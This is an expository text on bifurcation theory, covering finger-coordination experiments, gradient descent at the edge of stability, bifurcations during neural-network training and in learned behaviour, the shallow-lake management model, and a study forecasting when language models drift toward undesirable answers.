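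The equation predicts that recovery from a disturbance slows before the switch. With the values in the table, a small disturbance to antiphase halves in 0.7 seconds at b/a = 0.5 and in 3.5 seconds at b/a = 0.3. Experimenters tested this by disturbing the movement at different paces and timing its return. Fuchs and Kelso report that recovery slowed before the switch and that the natural fluctuations grew, both in close agreement with the theory.

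Wallenstein, Kelso and Bressler (1995) found the same sign in a related task, in which people began by moving between the beats and then spontaneously switched to moving on them. Fluctuations in relative phase increased before the switch, both in the movement and in electrical activity recorded from the scalp.

Slower recovery and larger fluctuations are evidence against a simple gearbox, but many other equations that lose stability smoothly also predict them. A more specific test uses limbs with different natural frequencies, such as an arm and a leg. The difference in frequency adds a constant to the right-hand side of the equation and breaks its symmetry. With a = 1 and a constant of 0.1, the antiphase target shifts by about 6° at b/a = 0.5 and 10° at 0.4, then vanishes in a saddle-node bifurcation at about 0.34. The switch should also happen more often in one direction round the cycle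 than the other. Fuchs and Kelso report that experiments confirmed these effects. Kelso helped devise the equation and took part in much of this work, so tests by unconnected groups would be stronger evidence.

### Switching on purpose

In their 1988 experiment, Kelso and colleagues asked whether the same equation constrains deliberate changes. Four people moved their fingers in one pattern at a set pace between 1.75 and 2.75 cycles per second. They followed a metronome for ten cycles and continued without it for ten more. A tone then signaled them to switch patterns immediately. The researchers timed each switch from the moment the relative phase left its old value until it had settled for two cycles.

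Switching from in-phase to antiphase took about twice as long as switching the other way, and the difference was highly significant in each of the four people. To model this, the researchers added a term for the intention:

dp/dt = −a sin p − 2b sin 2p − c sin(p − q)

Here q is the intended relative phase and c is the strength of the intention. The model keeps the earlier values of a and b, and uses c = 10 to give switching times of roughly the right size. At this strength, the intention makes the old pattern unstable. A small deviation then grows at a rate of 9 per second when the person is leaving antiphase, but 7 per second when leaving in-phase. The fluctuations around antiphase are also larger, so the deviation tends to start out larger. The model's mean switching times were 0.41 seconds from antiphase to in-phase and 0.85 seconds the other way.

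Since c is the same in both directions, the researchers did not fit the asymmetry separately. The model is also rough because it uses the same values of a and b at all five paces, although b/a is supposed to fall as the pace rises.

### Holding on and letting go

In *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026) tested the same people both when they let the pattern change ("let go") and when they tried to keep it ("hold on"). The metronome rose from 1.00 to 3.00 Hz (cycles per second) in steps of 0.25 Hz. Each person did four trials of about 85 seconds, one for each combination of starting pattern and instruction. The "let go" trial always came before the "hold on" trial for the same pattern, because people in a pilot study who held on first then found it very hard to let go.

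The researchers excluded two of the ten participants for poor timing or unclear signals. Three of the other eight never switched out of antiphase. The remaining five switched at frequencies between 1.50 and 2.25 Hz when they didn't resist the change. When told to stay in antiphase, three of these five did so to the end. The other two still switched, but at higher frequencies, one at 2.25 Hz instead of 1.75 Hz and the other at 2.50 Hz instead of 1.50 Hz.

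Holding on made the movement less steady at high speed. Among the five who switched, the standard deviation of relative phase in the antiphase trials was about 32° at slow paces under both instructions. At the three fastest paces, it was 53° when they held on and 34° when they let go, having already switched to in-phase. The effect of the instruction in these trials depended significantly on pace (p = 0.02), but the test treats repeated readings from five people as independent, which overstates the evidence. Participants also moved about 7% faster than the metronome when holding on and 3.5% faster when letting go, which may have added slightly to the instability.

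The delay fits the equation with the intention term. Aiming for antiphase raises its recovery rate from 4b − a to 4b − a + c. If c = a/2, the pattern stays stable until b/a falls to ⅛ instead of ¼.

The larger fluctuations are harder to interpret. Dechaux and colleagues estimated the ratio of recovery rate to noise from the spread of the relative phase. When people resisted switching beyond the pace at which they usually switched, this ratio was less than half its value just before a switch they didn't resist. In the original equation, such a low ratio would make a switch very likely. People usually didn't switch, so the researchers infer that the intention was strong, and that the noise must therefore have grown as well.

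But the same model can produce this result with constant noise, because intention also widens the basin. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.3 just before the switch, which makes the recovery rate 0.2 and the hump between the patterns 0.017 high. If b falls to 0.023 at a faster pace and the person tries to keep the pattern with c = 1, the recovery rate drops to 0.092, but the hump rises to 0.046. The fingers then wobble more but are less likely to switch.

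The in-phase results are also hard to reconcile with the model. If holding on adds c to the in-phase recovery rate, it should make that pattern steadier too. But the standard deviations at slow, medium and fast paces were 17°, 23° and 30° when people held on and 18°, 22° and 32° when they let go, which is no clear difference. Fluctuations also grew with pace, even though the in-phase pattern never lost stability. This growth is consistent with the equation, since the in-phase recovery rate, 4b + a, falls as b falls.

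### Description or explanation?

One could object that the equation describes the switch without explaining it. Its form was chosen to give two stable patterns, one of which can be lost, and it has no terms for nerves or muscles. Kelso replies that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for electrical currents in a nerve fibre, among the most successful in biology, were also explicitly an empirical description. Fuchs and Kelso accept that a model has little value if it only reproduces what was built into it, and they defend this one by pointing to its further predictions.

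The equation for p can also be derived by treating each finger as an oscillator with its own limit cycle. The fingers influence each other through a force equal to the difference in their velocities multiplied by α + β(x₁ − x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are their positions, α is negative and β is positive. Averaging over a cycle gives the equation for p, with b proportional to the square of the width of the swing. Antiphase is stable only while each finger swings further than √(−α/β) to either side. People make smaller movements as they speed up, so the derivation explains why antiphase can become unstable at a faster pace.

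The model's weak point is its formula for the force between the fingers. Fuchs and Kelso acknowledge that several formulas would work and that none is very intuitive. The mathematicians Leise and Cohen (2005), in *Nonlinear Oscillators At Our Fingertips*, call this choice a very difficult open problem. They point out that real hands switch within two or three cycles, whereas the model without noise takes many. With the values in their simulations, an error in the in-phase pattern takes about 14 seconds to halve. They note that adding noise can bring the model's recovery time after a small disturbance closer to the measured times.

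The equation therefore explains why the switch is abrupt, why it goes only one way and why instability precedes it, but not yet how the nervous system couples the fingers.

### The attractor and the person's aim

In a "let go" trial, the effective goal appears to change, because the relative phase stops returning to 180° after a disturbance and returns to 0° instead. Yet the person has been trying throughout to follow the beat without trying to control the pattern. Participants in the 2026 experiment kept within a few per cent of the metronome on average. If we describe the system by its pace instead of its relative phase, it shows no comparable loss of a target.

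The two people who only delayed the switch provide a more direct test. They were trying to stay in antiphase, but their fingers settled in-phase. If "goal" means what a person is trying to do, the attractor was not their goal. This doesn't contradict the definition of an effective goal, which doesn't depend on intention, but it shows that a system can lose an effective goal without any change of intention.

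In the equation, the person's aim is the parameter q, and the attractor can differ from it. If a = 1, b = 0.1 and q = 180°, antiphase is stable only when c is greater than 0.6. A person with c = 0.5 ends up in-phase, while a person with the same aim and c = 0.7 can stay in antiphase. The attractor also depends on how strongly the person pursues the aim, which c represents, and on what their hands would otherwise do.

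Changing the instruction can help separate these influences, but it doesn't provide a baseline without intention. Kelso points out that letting go is itself an intentional act. Some participants in the 2026 experiment said letting go was difficult, so the three who never switched may have been resisting the switch without meaning to.

A person can switch from antiphase to in-phase deliberately, after hearing a tone, or spontaneously, because antiphase has become unstable. Both switches end in the same pattern. In the 1988 model, an intention takes effect all at once, so recovery need not slow before a deliberate switch at a steady pace. Recovery that slowed before the switch would therefore favour the spontaneous explanation, though a person may also choose to switch because antiphase has become hard to maintain.

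## Gradient descent at large learning rates

In machine learning, the learning rate η corresponds to the metronome's pace. It sets how far gradient descent moves the weights at each step. With very small steps, training on a fixed loss steadily decreases the loss and cannot oscillate. Engineers often use steps large enough to overshoot a minimum, which can then stop being an attractor even though the loss has not changed.

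### Why the limit is 2

Each step subtracts η times the slope of the loss. As in the earlier example of a moving minimum, this multiplies a small distance from a minimum with curvature k by 1 − ηk. The distance shrinks only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires

0 < ηk < 2

With η = 0.1, the multiplier is −0.5 at k = 15 and −0.9 at k = 19, so the state crosses the minimum at every step but gets closer to it. At k = 21 the multiplier is −1.1, and each overshoot is 10% larger than the last.

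With many weights, the matrix of second derivatives has one eigenvalue for each independent direction, and the error along each direction evolves separately. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, reaches the limit first, so a minimum is stable only if its sharpness is below 2/η.

When the multiplier passes −1, the minimum undergoes a flip bifurcation, also called period doubling because the state can begin to alternate between two values. A smooth flow with one variable has no such bifurcation, because its state cannot cross the equilibrium.

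### A loss with two minima

The loss (u² − 1)²/4 has minima at u = 1 and u = −1. Its slope is u³ − u, so very small steps reproduce the two-well system dx/dt = x − x³. A step of any size gives

u → (1 + η)u − ηu³

The slope of this rule is 1 + η − 3ηu², which equals 1 − 2η at both minima. The slope there reaches −1 at η = 1, which agrees with the general limit because the curvature at each minimum is 2.

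Suppose the state then alternates between a and b. Each value must be the update of the other. Adding the two equations gives a² − ab + b² = 1, and subtracting them gives a² + ab + b² = 1 + 2/η. It follows that

ab = 1/η and (a − b)² = 1 − 1/η

This cycle exists only when η exceeds 1, and its width grows from zero, so the loss of stability is soft. At η = 1.05, the state alternates between 0.873 and 1.091.

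Over one full cycle, a small disturbance is multiplied by the product of the slopes at a and b, which is 9 − 2(1 + η)². This factor falls to −1 at η = √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236, where the cycle doubles to period four. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, computed the later stages for the same loss and found period eight near η = 1.29 and no cycle of period 64 or less from about η = 1.31.

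Until η reaches about 1.598, a state that has settled in one well stays there. For positive u, the rule rises to a peak and returns to zero at z = √((1 + η)/η). Setting its slope to zero puts the peak at u = z/√3, and its height there is

2(1 + η)z/(3√3)

While this height is below z, a state between 0 and z stays in that range. The height exceeds z when η > 3√3/2 − 1 ≈ 1.598. The state can then land beyond z, which makes its next value negative. At the threshold, the chaotic attractors in the two wells both touch the unstable point 0 and merge in a crisis, like those of the periodically forced particle described earlier.

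A second crisis sends the state to infinity. A step reverses the sign of u and makes it larger whenever u² exceeds 1 + 2/η, so beyond ±√(1 + 2/η) every overshoot is bigger than the last. Those two points form an unstable cycle on the basin boundary. The peak reaches this boundary when

4(1 + η)³/27 = η + 2

which η = 2 solves. At that value, writing u = √2 sin θ turns the rule into θ → 3θ, so the state wanders chaotically over the whole interval from −√2 to √2. Just above η = 2, a small gap opens around each peak. The method used for the logistic map gives a mean stay of 2.72/√(η − 2) steps, or about 27 steps at η = 2.01.

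| Learning rate η | η × curvature at the minima | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | below 2 | Rests at +1 or −1 |
| 1 to 1.236 | 2 to 2.47 | Alternates between two values in one well |
| 1.236 to about 1.31 | 2.47 to 2.62 | Cycles of period 4, 8 and so on in one well |
| about 1.31 to 1.598 | 2.62 to 3.20 | Often chaotic, in one well |
| 1.598 to 2 | 3.20 to 4 | Often chaotic, usually visiting both wells |
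| above 2 | above 4 | Diverges from almost every start |

### Soft and hard period doubling

Other losses lose stability abruptly. As with a Hopf bifurcation, a first Lyapunov coefficient separates the soft case from the hard one, but under the usual convention for a flip bifurcation a positive value means soft. For gradient descent with one weight, its sign is that of

3(L‴)² − L″L⁗

where the primes count derivatives of the loss L at the minimum. For the two-well loss this is 3 × 36 − 2 × 6 = 96, so the doubling is soft. The third derivative helps because it makes one side of the minimum flatter than the other, and the oscillation shifts towards the flatter side.

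For the loss u²/2 + u⁴/4, which steepens equally on both sides, the expression is −6. At η = 1.9 the minimum at 0 is still stable, but gradient descent diverges if it starts more than 0.23 away. As η approaches 2, the basin of attraction shrinks to nothing, and beyond 2 no small cycle replaces the minimum as an attractor.

### The edge of stability

Both examples keep the curvature at the minimum fixed while η rises. When engineers train a neural network, they often fix η, and the curvature changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues' 2021 paper *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* was the first systematic report of what happens then. They trained with full batches, so every step used the whole training set. The sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η and then stayed near that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling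 over longer periods.

*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) shows the same pattern in a three-layer network trained to classify small photographs. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, the sharpness levelled off near 4.

Training often does not diverge when the sharpness passes 2/η, although the simple stability limit implies that it should. Damian and colleagues explained why in 2022, calling the effect self-stabilisation. Let q be the displacement along the sharpest direction. The gradient contains a term proportional to q, which changes sign at each step and nearly cancels over two steps. It also contains ½q² times the gradient of the sharpness, which has the same sign at every step. The oscillation therefore pushes the weights towards lower sharpness.

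A model with two variables captures the feedback:

q → (1 − ηλ)q

λ → λ + η(s − ½gq²)

Here λ is the sharpness, s is the tendency of ordinary training to raise it, and g is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. Farid's version omits the ½, which changes the size of the oscillation but not the mechanism. With η = 0.1, s = 1 and g = 200, the threshold is 20. When q is tiny, the sharpness rises by 0.1 per step. Once it passes 20, the oscillation grows, and at q = 0.2 the sharpness falls by 0.3 per step. The two variables rise and fall in turn, like predator and prey populations.

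In 2024, Cohen and colleagues proposed the central flow, a differential equation for the path of the weights with the fast oscillation averaged out. In the two-variable model, the sharpness stays constant if q² = 2s/g, so the oscillation must have size 0.1. The central flow likewise holds the sharpness at 2/η while the weights keep moving, and Farid reports that it predicts the loss curves of real networks.

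These accounts explain why the sharpness stays near the threshold better than they explain why it rises to it. Researchers have derived the rise, called progressive sharpening, only in simplified models.

### Period doubling across a curve of minima

Large networks usually have continuous families of minima rather than isolated ones. In the two-weight network discussed earlier, which multiplies its input by ab, the minima form the curve ab = 1. The sharpness on this curve is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), so some minima can be stable and others unstable at the same learning rate.

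Farid ran this example with η = 0.95, for which the limit is 2.11. Training started near (1.6, 0.4), where the curvature across the curve was 2.74. The loss rose from 0.064 to 0.66 in two steps, then decayed as the weights settled at a minimum with sharpness 2.01.

This happens because each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r = ab − 1 is the error. A moderate error therefore brings the two weights closer in size, and on the curve ab = 1 equal weights have the lowest sharpness. With tiny steps, a² − b² would hardly change, and training from the same start would end at a sharpness of about 3.1.

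*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) generalises this picture by separating motion across the family of minima from motion along it. Across the family, the state undergoes a flip bifurcation, and the resulting oscillation can stay small if the first Lyapunov coefficient is positive. To leading order, an oscillation of size p moves the weights along the family by −ηp² times the gradient of the sharpness every two steps. The weights therefore drift towards flatter minima and can come to rest once the sharpness is low enough. In the two-weight network, the first Lyapunov coefficient is 16η/(a² + b²)², which is positive at every minimum.

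Gan's theorem says that gradient descent converges to some minimum in the family if it starts close enough to a chosen minimum and η is exactly 2 divided by the sharpness there. It assumes that:

- the loss has four continuous derivatives;
- each minimum in the family has a single sharpest direction;
- the curvature is zero only in directions along the family;
- the first Lyapunov coefficient is positive at the chosen minimum;
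- the sharpness changes along the family at that point.

The point (2, 0.5) meets these conditions, but (1, 1) does not, because the sharpness is at its minimum there and its slope along the curve is zero.

The theorem does not specify how close the starting point has to be. It also describes training near a minimum, but real networks can reach the edge of stability while their loss is still far from its lowest value. Gan considers the assumptions general enough for real networks and cites evidence that the coefficient is positive in some of them, but acknowledges that no theory explains why it should be positive.

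### Why the average curvature is 2/η

Litman derives the threshold without assuming that training is near a minimum. A step d equals −η times the gradient. To first order it lowers the loss by |d|²/η, and the curvature r along the step, suitably averaged, adds back ½r|d|². Adding up these changes over a whole run gives

Σ|d|²(2/η − r) = 2 × (total fall in the loss)

The average of r, weighted by squared step length, is therefore 2/η minus twice the fall in the loss divided by Σ|d|². If η = 0.1 and the loss falls by 2 in total, the average curvature along the steps is 19 when the squared steps add up to 4, and 19.99 when they add up to 400. If the loss stays bounded while Σ|d|² grows without limit, the average approaches 2/η.

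But a run can also converge. On a parabola with curvature 1, gradient descent with η = 0.1 from u = 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, and its squared steps add up to only 0.0526. The formula then gives 20 − 19 = 1, the parabola's true curvature. Litman says the result explains why training brings the curvature to 2/η from any starting point, but this claim is too strong, because the result shows what curvature a persistent oscillation must have but not that an oscillation will begin.

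Litman also finds the condition for small two-step cycles to exist near a minimum. It depends on the same combination of derivatives as Gan's coefficient, with the sign reversed. In two-layer linear networks of any width whose sharpest direction is unique, the cycle appears softly just above the critical learning rate.

### Measurements in a small transformer

Farid tested how far this picture holds in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model was tiny, with one block, two attention heads and a width of 32, which implies just under 10,000 weights. It learned to predict the next symbol in 64 randomly generated sequences of 13 symbols from an alphabet of 12. Farid trained it with full batches at 56 learning rates from 0.02 to 4, and repeated the sweep with three random seeds.

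In each sweep, 48 of the 56 runs trained without diverging, and all of these ended with the sharpness at or slightly above 2/η. At learning rates below 0.05, the loss alternated almost perfectly around its downward trend, with a typical correlation of about −0.98 between one step's deviation and the next. At rates of 1 or more, the typical correlation was between −0.66 and −0.32, so the oscillation was much less regular. With one seed, a run at a learning rate of 1.68 diverged but a run at 2.47 did not, so there was no clean threshold between successful training and divergence.

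This resembles the early part of the two-well example, but it does not establish that the same series of period doublings occurs. The loss was still drifting downwards, and Farid notes that the last 400 steps of each run were too few to resolve periods longer than two.

Closer analysis of 26 runs showed a larger difference from the simple models. Between two and six eigenvalues were above 2/η at once, and the sharpness was 5% to 14% above it. The sharpest direction also turned by a median of 86° from one step to the next. Yet the average curvature along the steps matched 2/η to within 0.2% in every run. That match is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because Litman's identity implies an approximate match whenever the loss changes slowly. The several unstable directions are more informative, because the two-variable model of self-stabilisation does not cover them and they cast doubt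 on whether Gan's assumption of a single sharpest direction suits even a small transformer.

The experiment also leaves out much of how companies train large models. They usually estimate the gradient from small random batches and use optimizers with momentum, such as Adam, which also rescales each weight's step. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) gives the limit for gradient descent with a common form of momentum as 2(1 + β)/(1 − β) instead of 2, where β sets how much of the previous motion carries over. At β = 0.9 the limit is 38. With small batches, a related measure computed on the batches stays at the threshold, while the sharpness of the full loss stays below it.

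A slow rise in sharpness can also delay the instability, as in the earlier examples of a drifting parameter. For momentum with β = 0.9, Itin calculates that if the sharpness starts at half its critical value and rises slowly, the oscillation regains its original size only when the sharpness is 8% above critical. In theory, the delay depends on the starting sharpness, but noise erases this dependence. Measurements in a network whose sharpness Itin raised at a controlled rate matched both predictions.

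### Different weights, same output

The learning rate can change which solution training finds. On the two-well loss, a run that starts at u = 1.5 with η = 0.1 ends at +1. With η = 0.9, the first step from the same start goes to −0.19, and the run ends at −1. Both minima are stable at both learning rates, so a large step can change the outcome even before any bifurcation. Above η = 1.598, the state can keep switching wells, and the well it ends in may depend on when the learning rate is lowered.

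As with a pitchfork, whether this matters depends on how the system turns u into an output. Flint's square-root program would give a different answer in the other well. But if the two-weight network starts with a = b = u, both weights follow the same rule as the two-well example, and the network multiplies its input by u², so it computes the same function at u = +1 and u = −1. The run that Farid followed had a tenfold spike in the loss and ended at different weights from those a small learning rate would have found, but the resulting network also multiplies its input by 1.

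In a larger network, two solutions that fit the training data equally well may behave differently on new inputs, so an unstable optimizer could affect which goal the network learns. A spike in the loss or a sharpness above 2/η doesn't show that the goal has changed. To test that, one would have to run the network from before and after the instability on the same inputs, including some it was not trained on, and check whether both versions steer towards the same outcomes.

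## Bifurcations in learning and bifurcations in learned behaviour

Large learning rates destabilise a network's weights during training. The network also has dynamics of its own, which can bifurcate while training runs smoothly. Anyone who claims that a model went through a bifurcation therefore has to say which quantities make up the system's state and which are its parameters.

| System | State | Parameters | Example of an attractor |
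|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights | Data and learning rate | Weights that training settles on |
| A trained agent | Its behaviour | The weights | An outcome the agent keeps returning to |
| A conversation | The text generated so far | Prompt and sampling temperature | A phrase the model keeps repeating |

(The sampling temperature controls how often a language model picks a word other than the most likely one.)

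Farid makes a similar division and adds the passage of an input through a model's layers, where the layer number plays the role of time. The weights stay fixed while a model generates text, and each training step usually changes them only slightly. Training therefore slowly shifts the agent's parameters, which is how systems typically reach a bifurcation.

### Smooth weights and abrupt behaviour

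Suppose an agent has one weight w and obeys

dx/dt = w + x − x³

This is the tilted two-well system with w in place of h. Each episode starts at x = 1 and lasts until the agent settles. Training starts at w = 0, and each step moves w 1% of the remaining distance towards −0.5. This is gradient descent on the loss ½(w + 0.5)², which has a single minimum, so training has no bifurcation.

After 146 steps, w is −0.3847 and the agent settles at 0.59. The next step lowers w by 0.0012, less than any step before it, and the agent settles at −1.155. If episodes last only 20 time units, the jump appears about a dozen steps later, because the agent lingers at the ghost of its old target.

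Training can also be erratic while behaviour barely changes. Let w = 0.2u², where gradient descent trains u on the earlier loss with two minima, (u² − 1)²/4. At a learning rate of 1.8, which is past several bifurcations and a crisis, u can jump between positive and negative values. But u² stays below 2, so w stays between 0 and 0.4, and an agent that starts at 1 settles between 1 and 1.16. If we then lower the learning rate until u settles, u may end at +1 or −1, but the agent ends at 1.09 in both cases.

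### Jumps in the loss of recurrent networks

The training loss usually depends on a system's behaviour, so a jump in behaviour can make the loss jump. Suppose we want the agent to settle at 0.3 and use the loss ½(x̄ − 0.3)², where x̄ is the point it reaches from x = 1. The slope of this loss with respect to w is (x̄ − 0.3) divided by the recovery rate, which rises from 0.57 at w = −0.3 to 3.75 at w = −0.384. When w crosses the saddle-node, the loss jumps from about 0.04 to 1.06 and the slope changes sign. Gradient descent then pushes w back across, and the cycle repeats. Training cannot reach the target, because no value of w gives the agent a stable state between −0.577 and 0.577.

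Doya (1991), in *A Study of Learning Algorithms for Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, described this problem for recurrent networks. Gradient descent relies on the error varying smoothly with the weights, but a network's output can jump at a saddle-node or a subcritical Hopf bifurcation. Doya argued that the network must cross such points to learn most significant tasks, such as a rhythm or several stable states, even though these points fill no volume in the space of weights. For example, a network with one resting state must go through a bifurcation before it can hold either of two memories. Doya warned that in the worst case learning never converges.

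Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, credit a 1992 paper by Doya with first pointing out that saddle-node bifurcations can occur during training even in a network with one unit. They prove more for networks built from max(0, z). In such a network with one unit, a positive state z updates to az + h and settles at h/(1 − a) if a is between 0 and 1. With h = 1, this value is 10 when a = 0.9 and 100 when a = 0.99, while its slope with respect to a rises from 100 to 10,000. As a approaches 1, the value goes to infinity. They call the change at a = 1 a degenerate transcritical bifurcation and prove that the gradient of the loss becomes infinite there, for networks of any size.

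They also state that the gradient vanishes when a target reaches the corner of max(0, z) and its behaviour changes. This seems too broad. Take the rule z → 0.5z + h for negative z and z → −1.5z + h for positive z. The target is at 2h while h is negative, and a cycle of two values replaces it as h rises through zero. At the corner, slightly changing the weight 0.5 doesn't move the target, because this weight multiplies a state of zero. But changing h still moves the target at a rate of 2, so the part of the gradient that depends on h need not vanish. The new cycle also grows from zero width, so this loss of stability is soft.

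In a small example with two trainable parameters, the loss jumped when each of two training runs crossed a bifurcation. The loss also jumped several times when the team trained a network with 272 parameters on the voltage of a rodent nerve cell. They traced one large jump to a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. The network had produced realistic spikes shortly before, but at the bifurcation its state diverged to minus infinity.

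These examples show that bifurcations can cause jumps in the loss, but not how often they do. Eisenmann and colleagues cite one earlier study that failed to find such a link and another that observed large gradients at bifurcations. An error can also drop abruptly without a bifurcation in the network, as it did in the networks with ghosts.

Generalized teacher forcing can keep the gradient finite by replacing the network's state during training with a mixture of that state and one inferred from the data. If the data's share is α, the multiplier in the one-unit network falls from a to (1 − α)a. With a = 1.1 and α = 0.2, it is 0.88, so the gradient stays finite. Eisenmann and colleagues prove a general version of this result and show an example in which forcing removed the jumps from the loss curve. However, a network with a = 1.1 still diverges when it runs without the data, so training must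 also bring a below 1.

Bifurcations are also useful in learning. A Hopfield network is a recurrent network that stores memories as attractors. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) reports that bifurcations in such a network create the memories, but also produce false memories and make it forget old ones.

### The same preferences and a different target

An optimizer's target can jump even when its preferences stay fixed. Wagener (2013), in *Shallow lake economics run deep*, analyses a planner who decides how much phosphorus fertiliser farmers may use around a lake. The concentration s of phosphorus in the water follows

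ds/dt = a − bs + s²/(1 + s²)

where a is the inflow from the fields and b is the rate at which phosphorus settles into the sediment. The last term stands for feedbacks such as the loss of water plants, which makes the lake murkier still. At b = 0.52, a clean lake turns murky when a rises past 0.074 and becomes clean again only when a falls below 0.020.

In the simplest version of the problem, the planner chooses one inflow for all time and judges the resulting steady state by the welfare function log a − cs². The first term is the benefit to farmers, and c measures how much pollution harms everyone who uses the lake. The table compares the best clean lake with the best murky one.

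| b | c | Welfare, best clean lake | Welfare, best murky lake | Phosphorus at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.30 | −2.64 | −2.60 | 2.15 |
| 0.52 | 0.31 | −2.64 | −2.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.53 | 0.31 | −2.60 | −2.58 | 2.10 |

Raising c from 0.30 to 0.31 makes the clean lake the better choice. If c is a market cost, the planner's preferences are unchanged, but if c is the weight the planner gives to lake users, those preferences have changed slightly. The last row avoids this ambiguity because only the lake differs. The lake removes phosphorus a little faster, and the best phosphorus level under the same welfare function is now seven times as high. Someone who saw only the lake might conclude that the planner had stopped caring about it.

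Both optima still exist after these switches, and only their ranking changes. A planner who compares every option switches immediately, whereas one who makes only small improvements stays at the old optimum. At b = 0.52, the second planner would keep the lake murky until c reached about 1.44, where the murky optimum disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation. This planner would then keep the lake clean even if c fell again, because the clean optimum exists for every positive c.

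In the full problem, the planner can change the inflow over time and discounts future welfare. *Bifurcations of optimal vector fields in the shallow lake model* (Kiseleva and Wagener, 2009) shows how a higher discount rate changes when optimal management leads to a clean lake from every starting state, and when it does so only from nearby ones. Asymptotically, giving the lake proportionally more weight can offset a higher discount rate.

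When the best destination depends on the starting state, there can be a threshold at which the planner is indifferent between two plans. *Genesis of indifference thresholds in discrete time optimal control problems* (Moghayer and Wagener, 2011) links the appearance of such thresholds to heteroclinic bifurcations, which are global bifurcations involving a path from one saddle to another. Here the saddles belong to the equations for the lake and the value the planner puts on a change in it.

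### Exploration by several learners

When several agents learn together, a temporary change in how they learn can permanently change their behaviour. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) studies a smooth form of Q-learning, in which agents come to favour actions that have brought high rewards. The exploration rate δ sets how often they try other actions.

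One of their games is a Stag Hunt. Two hunters earn 3 each if both hunt the stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns 2 and the stag hunter earns nothing. Suppose both explore at the same rate and both hunt the stag with probability p. They are at equilibrium when

δ ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2.5p − 1.5

The right-hand side is the extra payoff from hunting the stag. With almost no exploration, there are targets near p = 1 and p = 0, and the boundary between their basins is near 0.6. As δ rises, the upper target and the boundary approach each other, and they meet in a saddle-node bifurcation at δ ≈ 0.363. The hunters choose the stag 82% of the time just before the bifurcation and settle at less than 2% just after it. If exploration then falls back to zero, both end up hunting hares and earn half as much as before, although the game's payoffs never changed.

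Exploration by one agent can be enough to cause this. In another game, the same process moves two agents from an outcome where each gets 1 to an outcome where one gets 1.5 and the other 1.8. Leonardos and Piliouras construct games to prove that the gain or loss from exploring can be arbitrarily large. When two agents prefer different outcomes, the switch may reverse as exploration falls, depending on when and how much each agent explores. In a simulation with ten actions per agent, 100 runs from different starting points all ended at the same outcome after a period of high exploration.

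Here the agents learn their choice probabilities directly, so the same bifurcation occurs in both learning and behaviour.

### Tipping during a conversation

A language model's weights are fixed once it is in use, but its text can still change abruptly, for example when it leaves a repetition loop. If Δ measures how strongly the model favours the repeated word over its strongest competitor, the competitor is e^(−Δ/T) times as likely, where T is the sampling temperature. Leaving the loop within N words therefore takes a temperature of roughly Δ/ln N. With Δ = 3, this is 0.65 for 100 words and 0.33 for 10,000.

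Farid found this kind of noise-driven escape in two families of small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, although Δ grew for a while as the loop continued. The disappearance of loops above a certain temperature is not necessarily a bifurcation, because the apparent threshold depends on how long the model runs.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, try to predict when a model will move from desirable to undesirable answers. They use the vectors by which the model represents text internally. B is the average vector for six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". C is the average for the conversation so far. Their order parameter is

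x = C · (D − B)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If x is positive, they predict that the model will give an undesirable answer immediately. If x is negative, they predict a desirable answer first, and the sign of B · (D − B) determines whether it lasts.

A rough calculation shows why. Replacing the average C with a running total doesn't change the sign of x. If each desirable phrase adds B to this total, x changes by B · (D − B) per phrase. Suppose B = (1, 0), D = (1.2, 1) and the total starts at (1, −0.5). Then x starts at −0.3 and rises by 0.2 per phrase, so it is positive after two phrases. Johnson and Huo's formula for the delay also contains a factor e^(B·(C−B)), which equals 1 in this example.

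The tests used seven models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters. The prompts were questions about whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. In 19 of 21 cases, the method correctly predicted whether the undesirable answer would come immediately or later.

The score overstates the strength of this evidence. Johnson and Huo compare the score with the 50% expected from guessing, but the 21 cases share three prompts and several models come from the same family, so the cases are not independent. A rule that gave the same answer for each prompt, whatever the model, might also beat guessing. The method also reads the model's first generated token before predicting. The result depends on the chosen phrases too. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so their vectors are close together despite their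 opposite meanings. In a separate check of whole sentences, the method agreed with the sentence labels in 16 of 18 cases, and negation explained both failures.

Johnson and Huo also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm. A larger share of undesirable content earlier in a conversation predicted more of it in the next reply, while the conversation's length made no clear difference. This fits their account, but another explanation could be that some conversations concern harmful subjects throughout. The analysis used labels attached to the messages, so it did not test the vectors.

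### A new basin or a bifurcation?

Johnson and Huo describe the surface x = 0 as a tipping surface between two basins. This description fits the simple running-total model if B · (D − B) is negative and undesirable phrases also reinforce themselves, so that each kind of text leads to more of the same. A shock from a user's message or noise from random sampling can then carry x across zero without a bifurcation. Durstewitz and colleagues call tipping by noise N-tipping.

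Treating the prompt as a parameter doesn't change this conclusion. Two similar prompts on opposite sides of x = 0 can lead to opposite answers, but under either prompt the model could sustain both kinds of text.

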